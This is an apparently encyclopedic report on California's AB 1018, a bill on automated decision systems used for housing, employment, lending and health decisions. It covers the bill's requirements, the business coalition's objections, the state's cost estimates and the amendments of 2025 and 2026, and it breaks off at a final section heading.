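# Industry opposition to California's AB 1018 and the decision to hold the bill in September 2025

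## What AB 1018 would have required, and how a California bill is held over

Assembly Bill 1018 (AB 1018) was a California bill about software that scores, classifies or ranks people when an employer, landlord, lender, hospital or public agency makes a decision about them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member who chaired the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, introduced it in February 2025, and the Assembly passed it that June. In September, while a large coalition of business groups opposed it, Bauer-Kahan held the bill over to 2026. It lapsed that August without a vote of the full Senate.

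### The systems and decisions the bill covered

The bill's central term is automated decision system (ADS). CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of the bill's text, which defined an ADS as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that issues a "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The output had to assist or replace a person's discretionary judgement and materially affect people. The definition excluded spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases, but a regression formula could qualify as readily as a neural network. California law already contained a nearly identical definition, written for an inventory of the high-risk systems that state agencies use.

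The bill applied to any "covered ADS", meaning an ADS designed or used to make or facilitate a consequential decision. Later versions narrowed the term to systems that evaluate a particular person. A consequential decision was one that materially affected the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of something in a listed field. The version that passed the Assembly listed sixteen fields, including employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, insurance, utilities, legal services, elections, criminal sentencing and internet access.

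The bill would have placed duties on developers and deployers. It defined a developer as anyone who designs, codes, substantially modifies or otherwise produces the system, and a deployer as a person, business or public agency that uses it to make or facilitate a consequential decision. One company could be both. A deployer could also become a developer under the bill, for instance by using a system on 6,000 or more people within three years for a purpose its developer had not approved.

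### Two earlier bills

AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's third attempt. The first, AB 331, dates from January 2023 and covered housing, employment, education, health care, financial services and criminal justice, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, records that AB 331 died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

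The second bill, AB 2930, got further. It passed the Assembly on 21 May 2024, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2930* (2024). It also began as a broad bill, but by the end of August amendments had limited it to employment. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the bill went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned on 31 August 2024. The inactive file lists bills that have reached the floor of a house but are set aside without a vote. The Bloomberg Law report also credits Bauer-Kahan's efforts with helping to inspire Colorado's law on AI bias, the first of its kind in the country.

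Under the text of AB 1018's predecessor in CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024), a company whose assessment found a reasonable risk of unlawful discrimination could not use the system until it had reduced that risk. AB 1018 contained no such ban. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's first hearing, says this was because the old test forced businesses to write what amounted to a legal opinion about their own products. Under the new bill, they would provide facts instead. AB 1018 also added independent audits, which neither earlier bill had contained and which the analysis described as controversial.

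### The June 2025 text, followed through one refusal

If a renter applies for an apartment owned by a large property company that buys tenant screening from an outside vendor, the vendor is the developer and the property company is the deployer. The bill would not apply if the vendor only gathered the renter's credit history and past eviction filings into a file, but it would apply once software turned that file into a score or a yes-or-no recommendation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew this distinction when it discussed the tenant screening industry.

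AB 1018 would have required a vendor to test new screening software for each use it approved before putting the software on the market, and to document the expected accuracy and reliability. The vendor would also have had to record whether it intended any disparate treatment (different treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race or disability) and whether a disparate impact (a different effect on a group that shares such a characteristic) was reasonably likely. For each disparate treatment or impact, the vendor would have had to document whether it was necessary and whether the vendor had considered alternatives. The vendor would have had to repeat this work every year and after any substantial modification. Software already on the market before 2026 would have needed its first test by 1 January 2027.

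This study was called a "performance evaluation" in the June 2025 text. The amendments of 5 September 2025 renamed it an "impact assessment", a term that in the June text had meant the auditor's study of a system already in use.

An independent auditor would then have had to check that the vendor had met its testing duties. The vendor would have had to publish a high-level summary of the auditor's feedback and give the property company the test results and instructions for use. If the audit was not complete by the testing deadline, the vendor would have had to keep the software off the market until it was.

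AB 1018 set no threshold that software had to meet, so a vendor could still sell a product that turned away Black renters at a higher rate, as long as the vendor had documented the disparity. The committee's analysis relied on existing civil rights law to give companies a strong reason not to release such a product, since a written record of a known disparity could become evidence in a discrimination case.

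From 1 January 2027, the property company would have had to tell the renter in plain language, before making its decision, that it would use a covered ADS, which product and version it was, what personal characteristics the software assessed, where the information came from and whether a person would review the result. It would then have had to offer a reasonable opportunity to opt out, and judge the application without the software if the renter did. A landlord could not have refused an opt-out, because the bill allowed a deployer to do so only in a medical emergency or, for financial services, if it was an institution subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law.

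If the renter did not opt out, scored badly and was refused, the company would have had to send a second notice within five days. It had to set out the characteristics the software used, any key parameters with a disproportionate effect on the outcome, and the part human judgement played. The June text required this notice after every consequential decision, favourable or not. The 2026 versions required it only after an adverse outcome, roughly a decision that denies or materially worsens a person's access to something.

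The renter now had 30 business days to correct wrong information, such as an eviction filing that belonged to somebody with the same name, and to appeal the refusal itself. The company had 30 business days to deal with a properly documented request. If it found that the correction would change the result, or that the original decision was wrong, it had another 30 days to correct the decision. Together, these periods could last nearly four months, by which time the apartment would probably have another tenant. The committee's analysis acknowledged this problem, using the example of a job that has already gone to someone else, and noted that a deployer could deny an appeal if it explained why.

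If the company's use of the software directly affected 6,000 or more people in a three-year period, it would also have had to hire an independent auditor before 1 January 2030 and every three years after that. The auditor would have compared the software's observed accuracy with what the vendor had predicted and recorded any disparate impacts that had occurred. A summary would have gone on the auditor's website. A landlord with a few dozen units would not have needed an audit but would still have had to provide the notices and appeals.

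If either company broke these rules, the renter could not sue under the bill but kept any right to sue under other laws. The Attorney General, district attorneys, county counsel, city attorneys, some city prosecutors and the state's Civil Rights Department could enforce the bill, as could the Labor Commissioner in employment cases. A court could order a company to change its conduct, award legal costs and impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The Attorney General could demand an unredacted copy of any test or audit within 30 days. Each further day that a company used the system without handing over the copy counted as another violation, so 30 more days could in principle cost it $750,000.

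### The sponsors' case and its evidence

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organization that backs it, while the legislator who carries it is its author. AB 1018 had two sponsors in 2025: SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, and TechEquity Action, an advocacy group. They and several dozen allies made their case in a joint letter, which one signatory, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, published as EPIC's *[Support] AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The signatories argued that automated decision systems already govern access to housing, care, work and credit, and that the people affected often cannot tell. They asked for testing before use, notice, an explanation afterwards and some control for those people, and they called these protections more urgent because the federal government was retreating from AI safeguards.

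Two pieces of evidence supported the claim of harm. The first was the letter's statement that banks' lending models were "twice as likely" to deny Black applicants as white applicants with the same financial profile. The source is a 2021 investigation by Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of The Markup, a technology news outlet, who analysed more than two million conventional mortgage applications from 2019 and held 17 factors constant. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the investigation found that, compared with similar white applicants, lenders were 40 percent more likely to turn down Latino applicants, 50 percent more likely to turn down Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, 70 percent more likely to turn down Native American applicants and 80 percent more likely to turn down Black applicants.

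The letter therefore rounded the figure up. It also attributed to lenders' software a disparity that The Markup had found in lenders' final decisions. Algorithms play a large part in those decisions, but not the only one. The public data also left out credit scores, so applicants who looked alike in the analysis may have looked different to the bank. The disparity is large enough to be worrying however it is interpreted, but it is weaker evidence that a particular model discriminates. Outsiders can hardly establish that without the kind of testing the bill would have required.

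The health-care evidence is stronger. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial system that hospitals use to pick out patients for extra care. They compared risk scores with actual health for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large academic hospital, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The fault lay in the software itself, which predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for need, although the health system had historically spent less on Black patients with the same conditions. Correcting for this would have raised the Black share of patients flagged for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

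Besides bias, the committee's analysis cited systems that worked badly for everyone. A sepsis warning tool installed in hundreds of American hospitals had tested well internally, but a 2021 study found that it missed two thirds of cases. COMPAS, a program that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, used 137 data points and was no more accurate than a forecast based on age and number of prior offences. Such examples explain why the bill required developers to test for accuracy as well as for disparities between groups. The bill's author chaired the committee whose staff compiled them.

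### How a bill passes, and how it waits

A bill must pass both houses of California's legislature, the Assembly and the Senate. In each house it goes first to one or more policy committees, which consider its merits, and then, if it would cost the state money, to an appropriations committee. That committee places expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decides on them together late in the process. A bill that survives goes to the floor for a vote of the whole house. If the second house has changed the bill, the first must vote again to accept the changes. The governor may then sign or veto it. A veto was a real possibility for a bill on this subject. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 892, which would have set standards for the state's purchases of automated decision systems, saying that parts of it would disrupt existing technology projects and raise their cost.

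AB 1018 won every recorded vote it faced in 2025.

| Date | Stage | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 9–3 |
| 29 April | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 8–3 |
| 23 May | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 10–3 |
| 2 June | Assembly floor | 50–16 |
| 15 July | Senate Judiciary Committee | 11–2 |
| 29 August | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–2 |

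Another 13 Assembly members had no recorded vote on 2 June. Supporters welcomed the result, and EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems Passes California* (2025) compared the bill to Colorado's AI Act. The text was already changing by the time the Senate committees voted, and in July Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the opt-out, among other things.

A house does not have to hold a floor vote on a bill that has passed its committees. The bill can go to the inactive file instead. The legislature works in two-year sessions, and a bill left unfinished at the end of the first year, known as a "two-year bill", can be taken up again in the second. AB 2930 went to the inactive file on the last night of a session's second year and died there. AB 1018 went there in September 2025, halfway through the 2025–2026 session, which left the Senate almost a year to hold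 a floor vote. The bill needed 21 ayes to pass.

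## Who opposed the bill, and their arguments on scope, vagueness, innovation and cost

By September 2025, more organizations opposed AB 1018 than supported it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025), a briefing for senators ahead of a possible floor vote, lists 57 supporters and 85 opponents, although two of the opposing entries appear to be duplicates. The bill had 41 opponents at its first hearing in April.

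### The coalition

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the opposition. The technology industry's main trade associations joined it, including TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Salesforce and Workday. But technology groups were a minority of the listed opponents. Banks, credit unions, mortgage lenders, insurers, hospitals, doctors' associations, staffing firms and retailers also opposed the bill, as did about a dozen local chambers of commerce, mostly from around Sacramento. These businesses mostly buy decision software rather than build it, and the bill would have made many of them deployers.

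Some opponents were open to an amended bill. In April the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded 19 of the 41 opponents as "oppose unless amended", including the associations of bankers, hospitals and physicians. The September list no longer separated this group from the other opponents. The Business Software Alliance supported mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems and offered its own definitions for the bill in a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Assembly Bill 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

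CalChamber set out the joint case in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a letter of 15 April that it revised and resent on 24 June and 13 August. TechNet also ran video advertisements and published *AB 1018 will Harm Small Businesses, Deter Innovation and Undercut California's Economy*, in which its regional director, Robert Boykin, said the bill missed its goal and cast "an overly broad net".

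### Why the courts objected

Several public bodies also opposed the bill, including the University of California, Los Angeles County, the state's association of election officials and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. The council explained its position in August in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025* (2025). The council shared the aim of keeping people in charge of decisions, but it feared losing software that judges use every day.

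Courts use risk assessment tools when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Nonprofits, universities and state governments build these tools. After speaking to the developers, the council concluded that they lacked the money and the commercial motive to comply with AB 1018, so the courts might have to stop using the tools.

State law requires the courts to use some of their software. Judges must consider particular risk assessments when dealing with sex offenders. Another law required the Judicial Council of California to create MyCitations, a website where drivers who cannot afford a traffic fine can ask for a reduction. The council said that without money to test and monitor MyCitations, the courts would have to break either AB 1018 or the law that created the site. It asked the legislature to exempt the judicial branch, and repeated the request in its *Senate Floor Alert*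 (2025).

Supporters had good reason to want these tools covered. The Assembly committee cited a 2016 ProPublica investigation in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS, which forecasts reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. It also cited an Ohio tool that several other states had adopted even though its developers had trained it on only 452 defendants. The council answered that California already regulates pretrial tools. The council must publish yearly data on their accuracy by race and gender, and the courts must validate each tool at least every three years. Those rules duplicate much of the testing in AB 1018, but they cover a tool's average accuracy and do not give defendants an explanation of their own scores.

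### Tools that only assist a person

CalChamber mainly objected to the word "facilitate" in the definition of a covered ADS. The coalition wanted the bill to cover only systems that entirely replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. CalChamber (2026) still called this industry's "#1 concern" a year later.

The August letter gave examples of what the broader wording might cover: a calendar that shows whether a business can offer an interview by a certain date, software that routes callers to the right hospital department, a program that assesses whether a company needs more staff, and a climate model that suggests ways to cut emissions. Some of these examples are weak. A climate model does not score or rank anyone for a job or a loan, and a calendar of free slots looks much like the databases that the bill excluded.

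The coalition said that job search and recommendation features could not be used to discriminate against candidates. The Senate Judiciary Committee, however, described federal claims, since settled, that Meta had targeted housing advertisements using algorithms that relied partly on race, national origin and sex. Such targeting can exclude people before any landlord has made a decision.

The Assembly committee defended the definitions as broadly in line with related bills, but it conceded that they "arguably encompass technologies that pose little threat of discrimination" and called for further discussion of the bill's scope. The concession is significant because Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee.

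CalChamber's alternative would have defeated much of the bill's purpose. A judge makes the final decision after seeing a COMPAS score, and a property manager can usually overrule a tenant screening score, but this kind of human control may mean little in practice. In 2022 Toronto used software to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. According to the committee, beaches stayed open on 64 percent of the days when the water was unsafe, and officials never overrode the software.

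Some options fell between these two positions. AB 2930 had covered software that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning it could change the outcome. The Business Software Alliance proposed covering systems intended for decisions to grant or deny something in seven fields, such as housing, credit and health care, instead of the sixteen on Bauer-Kahan's list.

### Vague terms and heavy penalties

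State agencies gave the clearest evidence that the bill's terms were vague. The State Water Board told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the definition of an automated decision system could include "excel workbooks", which its staff use throughout their programmes and which inform decisions the bill might treat as consequential. The board said it would have to spend millions of dollars a year on compliance or find ways to analyse data without any tool that might meet the definition.

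The Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation read the same definition differently. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the department reported that it used nothing it considered an ADS, and so expected no immediate costs. It then listed several risk assessment tools it uses, including COMPAS and Static-99R, a test for sex offenders. The Judicial Council had named Static-99R as a tool that AB 1018 would affect.

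The state's inventory of high-risk systems is poor evidence that the definition is clear, although supporters could point out that AB 1018 took the definition from it almost unchanged. CalMatters reported that in May 2025 the California Department of Technology found no high-risk automated systems at any state agency, despite evidence that agencies had used them. The inventory covers a somewhat narrower group of systems than AB 1018 would have, but that can hardly explain why one reading of the definition covers no systems and another covers ordinary spreadsheets.

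Employers had similar doubts. In a March 2025 letter, SHRM, the human resources association, asked whether the bill would cover software that sorts résumés by keyword, plans shifts or collects performance figures. The question was reasonable because the bill's list of employment decisions was broad.

The coalition also complained that a court could impose $25,000 "per violation" although the bill did not make clear what counted as one violation. A faulty assessment might count as one violation, one for each error, or one for each person affected. California's privacy law, by comparison, sets fines of up to $2,500, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional. The Assembly committee agreed that the bill might need to clarify the term.

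AB 1018 did not make it a violation in itself for software to produce different results for different groups. The coalition's warning that a hospital could be fined merely for such a difference therefore does not match the bill either.

CalChamber also asked that the Attorney General be the only enforcer, that companies get 60 days to fix a violation before facing penalties, and that the bill preempt local law so California's 482 municipalities and 58 counties could not write conflicting rules. The committee saw some merit in a uniform rule if it was strong enough.

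### Notices, opt-outs and appeals

The coalition wanted to delete all of the bill's notice and appeal rights. Its most detailed example, in the June letter, was a staffing agency recruiter who searches a résumé database, a job board or the open internet for people who suit a vacancy. The software has already ranked these people by the time the recruiter knows who they are, so advance notice would have to go to everyone who might appear in a search. Everyone the software passed over could then expect an explanation and a right to appeal, which the coalition said could mean thousands of notices a day.

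Other examples concerned the opt-out. A factory might use cameras to stop workers without helmets from entering a dangerous area, and could not sensibly pause to ask them whether they wanted a human to decide instead. Hospitals rely on algorithms in MRI machines and laboratory tests, often with no clinical alternative.

The Assembly committee accepted that the bill might need more exceptions, but did not see why notices and opt-outs were unworkable in every case. The coalition suggested a simpler notice, such as a pop-up on the employment page of an agency's website. This would tell job seekers that the agency used such software, but not why they had been rejected.

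A group of financial associations, including the California Credit Union League, objected in writing that an appeal would require manual underwriting, in which a person assesses a mortgage application without scoring software. They said the industry had not regularly worked that way for almost three decades and no longer had a manual process that could handle the volume. They added that federal law already requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why and to give them a way to dispute inaccurate information.

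The federal rules show that part of the bill would have been redundant for lenders, but also that companies can send individual explanations in large numbers, at least to people who have applied for something. Appeals are more difficult, and the committee conceded that they raised "more substantial workability questions". A lender could have denied an appeal with an explanation instead of rebuilding manual underwriting, but this would have made the right to appeal much less useful to borrowers.

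### Whether mandatory audits would enrich a few auditors

According to the June letter, very few companies, "and potentially only one", could carry out the audits in AB 1018, so auditors could charge what they liked and developers would pass the cost on to customers. The coalition also objected to showing confidential systems to outsiders who might be competitors or even "foreign adversaries". In August it added that developers would have to do the work twice, because the auditor would only check whether they had carried out their own tests properly.

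The Business Software Alliance argued that the quality of audits might vary widely because no professional body certifies AI auditors, as one does in accounting. It preferred assessments that companies conduct themselves.

The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that mandatory audits would stop companies from gaining an advantage by neglecting safety and provide evidence for regulators who lack the staff and expertise to examine the systems. It cited a 2024 report by the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which called independent audits central to holding AI companies accountable. The report also recommended certifying auditors and said that much work on standards remained, which supports the Alliance's point. Bauer-Kahan had a second bill to address this, AB 1405. It would have enrolled AI auditors with the state and set minimum standards for their work, according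 to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

CalChamber overstated parts of its case against audits. It cited no source for the claim that there might be only one auditor, and New York City already required independent bias audits of hiring software. The coalition said that auditors would face no liability and that companies would be responsible for an auditor's failures. But the Assembly committee described auditors as liable under the bill, and reported that a company's responsibility for its contractors did not extend to auditing. Developers could also redact trade secrets from what they gave an auditor. The shortage of auditors was a better argument for delaying the requirement than for removing it.

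### Existing law, and whether software is fairer than people

CalChamber argued that discrimination by software was already illegal, because civil rights law applies regardless of the technology. It also objected that AB 1018 defined "disparate impact" as any different effect on a protected group, whereas employment law requires the effect to be disproportionate and harmful. A company's assessment could therefore report a disparate impact that no court would recognize.

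The definitions did differ, though by June amendments had limited the bill's definition to assessments and internal compliance. The Assembly committee agreed that existing law applied, but said that people can seldom see how a system reached its result, and so need the written record that AB 1018 would have created. The coalition feared that a mistake in an assessment could count as evidence of intentional discrimination under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, California's law against discrimination by businesses. Under the bill, compliance was relevant to such a claim but did not decide it, which the committee called "an evidentiary truism".

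The coalition also argued that software may be less biased than the people it assists, and easier to inspect. It said that if the bill made the software too risky to use, employers would return to human judgement, which has a long history of prejudice. SHRM offered data from its 2024 survey of more than 2,300 human resources professionals. About a third of those whose organizations used AI thought it had made their hires more diverse. Among those using AI for recruitment, 88 percent said it saved time or increased efficiency, but only 20 percent said it improved their ability to reduce bias.

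These are users' opinions, and SHRM did not measure whom the employers hired. Amazon had the opposite experience. It trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and found by 2015 that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Opponents of the bill can point out that Amazon found the fault without a law requiring it to look, as CalChamber would expect of a responsible company. Supporters can reply that Amazon had to test the tool to find the fault, and that the argument that software is easier to inspect than a person holds only if somebody inspects it.

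### The effect on small firms

The bill would have affected small businesses mostly through software prices. In the Connected Commerce Council's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), 21 signatories, including the owners of a bicycle shop, a café and a construction company, told senators that the bill would force toolmakers to raise prices. They wrote that they had only recently gained access to AI tools that large companies already used and could not do without them.

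Vendors would plausibly pass on some of their costs, but the letter did not estimate the increase or name a tool that the bill would affect. AB 1018 would not have covered software that a shop uses to write advertisements or manage stock, so the effect on such businesses would have depended largely on how they hire.

CalChamber wanted to exempt every business with 100 or fewer employees. The Assembly committee objected that a start-up with few staff can produce widely used software, and preferred to base the audit threshold on the number of people affected. SHRM had already warned about this kind of threshold. A single job posting can attract thousands of applications, so a small employer could affect more than 6,000 people in three years while hiring few of them.

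### What the cost estimates counted

The most detailed cost figures came from the Senate Appropriations Committee, which collected estimates from the public bodies that would have to comply with the bill or enforce it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted them in September.

| Public body | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| UC Health (University of California) | $42 million once, about $24 million ongoing |
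| State Controller | $1.4 million in each of the first two years, then $761,000 a year |
| Department of Justice | $2.5 million or less |
| Civil Rights Department | $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year |
| Health and Human Services | Low millions to low tens of millions a year |
| State Water Board | Probably millions a year |
| Judicial Council | Probably hundreds of millions a year |
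| All affected state agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions a year |
| Local agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions a year |

That September the coalition sent senators a one-page appeal, CCIA's *Floor Alert*, which said the bill would cost the first four bodies in the table "nearly $80 million" but did not show the calculation. UC Health's two figures add up to $66 million. Adding the Department of Justice's $2.5 million and every yearly figure listed for the Controller and the Civil Rights Department brings the total to about $76 million.

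That sum combines a one-time expense with recurring ones, and counts some bodies for more years than others. If UC Health's ongoing cost is annual, the same estimates come to a one-time $42 million plus roughly $29 million a year. "Nearly $80 million" is therefore more than the recurring yearly cost but less than the almost $190 million the four bodies would spend over five years.

The alert also said that the Senate's analysis showed the bill "will" cost the state hundreds of millions. The committee had been more cautious, describing the largest costs as unknown. The Judicial Council estimated that complying would cost the courts $200 million to $300 million a year, including the cost of moving every trial court onto one data system. If the courts instead gave up the software and did the work by hand, the council expected them to spend between $120 million and more than $200 million a year,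 and defendants to wait longer in jail. The courts would face one of these costs, not both. The council did not break down either figure.

Some of the estimates were also out of date by the time senators received them. The figure for all state agencies still included the cost of opt-outs, which Bauer-Kahan had removed from the bill in July. Health and Human Services based its estimate partly on the spread of generative AI, which the 5 September amendments excluded. CalMatters reported that the estimates surprised Bauer-Kahan, given the outlet's earlier findings about the state's use of such systems.

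These are all costs to government. The committee had to estimate the effect on public budgets, so it did not count what patients would gain from better care or renters from corrected records, or what agencies would save by avoiding software that does not work. It also did not estimate the cost to business.

The floor alert put the cost to businesses at "billions" but cited no study. The August letter discussed audits at length without saying how much one would cost. It said that many companies already conduct impact assessments. For those companies, the bill would have added only part of the cost of testing.

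## What the amendments of 2025 and 2026 conceded

The Senate amended AB 1018 five times after the Assembly passed it. The first amendments, on 3 July 2025, left the opt-out, appeals and audits in place. The amendments of 17 July and 5 September 2025 and of 21 and 28 August 2026 gave opponents much of what they had asked for.

### July 2025: the opt-out and the deployers' audits

The bill still contained the opt-out and the deployers' audits when the Senate Judiciary Committee voted on 15 July, but both were gone from the text of 17 July, which CalMatters reproduces with the other versions. Developers still had to hire auditors, but not until 2030, and they had to repeat their tests only once a year instead of after every substantial modification.

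Lenders gained the most. Bauer-Kahan agreed to exempt developers subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act from all developer duties for financial services software, so a bank that built its own lending model would not have had to test it, although biased lending models were the sponsors' first example of harm.

In its August letter, CalChamber complained that Bauer-Kahan had promised a general notice before decisions instead of one written for each person, but that the July text only let companies send the notice by automatic reply. The complaint was fair, since the required contents had barely changed. CalChamber also welcomed the removal of local enforcers, but this was a mistake because district attorneys and the lawyers for the largest cities could still sue.

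### September 2025: a narrower definition

Under the amendments of 5 September, a covered ADS had to "profile" somebody, meaning that it took in a person's information and produced a score, classification or recommendation about that person. This excluded several of CalChamber's examples, such as the climate model. The amendments also excluded spreadsheets, whose possible coverage had worried the State Water Board.

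The bill did not cover generative AI unless it was intended or advertised for consequential decisions. It would probably not have covered a general chatbot that a manager happened to use to rank applicants.

Other exemptions covered systems whose sole purpose was advertising, physical security, military use or stopping payment fraud. The advertising exemption is hard to reconcile with the case for the bill, because the Senate Judiciary Committee had used Meta's housing advertisements to show why such systems needed regulating.

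Staffing agencies also got an exception. Employers would not have had to send an explanation after software sorted résumés by genuine job requirements, but rejected candidates would have kept their rights to correct information and appeal. Any deployer could now give the pre-decision notice through a general statement on its website, which partly kept the promise from July.

The amendments cut the record-keeping period from ten years after a system's last use to five. CalChamber had asked for one year in total. They also gave courts a list of factors to weigh when setting a penalty, including the severity of the misconduct, whether it was wilful and what the defendant could afford. The maximum stayed at $25,000 per violation, and the bill still did not define a violation. By this point the bill also provided that noncompliance did not by itself create a presumption of unlawful intent under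 the Unruh Civil Rights Act. Such a presumption had been one of the coalition's main fears.

Even after these amendments, the Judicial Council of California remained opposed unless the legislature amended the bill further, because criminal justice was still on the bill's list of fields.

### 21 August 2026: the end of testing

When the bill returned almost a year later, Bauer-Kahan had dropped impact assessments and third-party audits, along with the Attorney General's power to demand copies of them and a ban on advertising claims that the tests did not support. The bill now required developers to give deployers instructions, explain whether deployers could adjust the system with further data, supply the technical information deployers needed to comply, and keep records.

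Removing testing was the largest concession. The Assembly committee had expected a written record of disparities to discourage companies from selling biased software. Without testing, the bill could still help someone who had been refused something, but that person could rarely tell from one refusal whether the software treated a whole group worse.

The amendments cut the list of consequential decisions from sixteen fields to seven: employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, government benefits and services, and insurance. The fields removed included utilities, criminal justice, elections, legal services and internet access. The bill therefore no longer covered the pretrial tools that the Judicial Council had defended. Within education, it stopped covering software that detects cheating or supervises exams.

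The amendments largely exempted hospitals, doctors and health plans regulated by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. These would still have had to follow the bill when making employment decisions or deciding whether a patient qualified for financial help, and to give patients notice before a decision. A patient scored by the hospital software that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found to be biased would have received that notice, but no explanation or chance to appeal. The amendments also exempted medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration.

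The new text for lenders was a clumsy attempt to avoid duplicating federal notices. Under one clause, a federal notice sufficed only if it also met AB 1018's requirements, but under the next, a creditor that complied with federal law did not need to send a separate notice.

The rights to an explanation, correction and appeal now applied only to adverse outcomes, and companies had 30 days instead of five to send the explanation.

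The Orange County Business Council called the changes to the bill "meaningful improvements" in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). It stayed opposed because the bill would still create a compliance and liability regime specific to California. No amendment could have met that objection without removing the bill's substance.

### 28 August 2026: enforcement and small employers

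A week later, the Senate amended the bill again and made the Attorney General its only enforcer. If the Attorney General thought a company could fix a violation, the company would have 60 days to do so before the state could sue. This cure period would not have protected companies that knowingly broke the law or developers that had already received a notice of violation, and it would have expired on 1 January 2030.

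The amendments limited the duty to offer correction and appeal to deployers with more than 25 employees. The Senate's floor analysis of 30 August says they also removed state agencies from the bill, though it still reprinted the agencies' cost estimates from 2025.

The amendments also shortened both notices. Before a decision, a deployer had to state that it used a covered ADS and explain how to get more details. After an adverse outcome, it had to describe the decision and the ADS's role in it, but the person affected had to request the rest of the information.

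New exemptions covered laboratory tests, drug manufacturing, anti-money-laundering controls, and fraud prevention more generally. Together with the earlier exemption for medical devices, these covered the MRI machines and kidney tests mentioned in CalChamber's letters. Another change would have added a requirement that developers update their instructions after a substantial modification.

### How many of the coalition's demands were met

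| Demand | Position in the last text | Date of change |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only systems that replace human judgement | Not met: the bill still covered systems that "facilitate" a decision, though in fewer fields | – |
| Exempt businesses with 100 or fewer employees | Partly met: those with 25 or fewer were exempt from correction and appeal only | 28 August 2026 |
| Delete notices, correction and appeal | Partly met: shorter notices, with most rights limited to adverse outcomes | 5 September 2025 to 28 August 2026 |
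| Delete third-party audits | Met | 17 July 2025 for deployers, 21 August 2026 for developers |
| Make the Attorney General the only enforcer | Met | 28 August 2026 |
| Allow 60 days to fix violations | Mostly met: exceptions applied and the rule expired in 2030 | 28 August 2026 |
| Bar local rules | Not met | – |
| Keep records for only one year | Partly met: five years after last use | 5 September 2025 |

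The coalition described the amendments less generously in its last floor alert, an undated page published by CCIA. It told senators that the amendments did not make the Attorney General the only enforcer or allow 60 days to fix a violation. The alert mentions notices of adverse outcomes, which entered the bill on 21 August 2026, so the coalition almost certainly wrote it between then and 28 August. Both statements were still true during that period, but they were false of the final text.

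Within a week, the final amendments granted two of the alert's demands and part of a third, the exemption for smaller businesses. They did not grant its two highest-ranked demands, which were to limit the bill to tools that replace people and to remove the provisions on notices, correction and appeal. They also did not add local preemption. The coalition had been making all of these demands since 2025, so the timing does not show that the alert produced the changes.

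### The objections that remained

Health care groups made the most specific remaining objection. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 1018* (2026), a floor alert of 26 August, they argued that doctors and nurses constantly combine test results, risk scores, alerts and their own judgement. They said there is often no identifiable moment when software "facilitates" a decision and a clinician then "finalizes" it, so a hospital could not know when to give notice.

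They also doubted that a general website notice would be enough, because the bill required details specific to the patient or doctor, such as contact information for the doctor making the decision. The amendments two days later largely resolved this by requiring the notice only to explain how to obtain contact details. A hospital would still have had to find every covered system it used and keep the notice up to date.

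The alert also cited a state projection that California could be short of about 61,000 nurses by 2033, and warned that the bill would discourage hospitals from using software to plan shifts. The health exemption did not cover employment, so hospitals would have owed explanations and appeals to staff who suffered an adverse outcome, but so would other employers of their size.

Chamber of Progress called the amendments "a small step in the right direction" in a statement quoted in the 30 August floor analysis. The group said companies would still have to identify covered systems, send notices, handle appeals, train staff and manage legal risk. Much of this list matches the coalition's floor alert almost word for word, so Chamber of Progress may have written it before the final amendments.

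Those costs were real, although the group did not estimate them. Its other objection, that the bill did not define "natural person", was weak because that is the ordinary legal term for a human being as opposed to a company.

### Who changed sides

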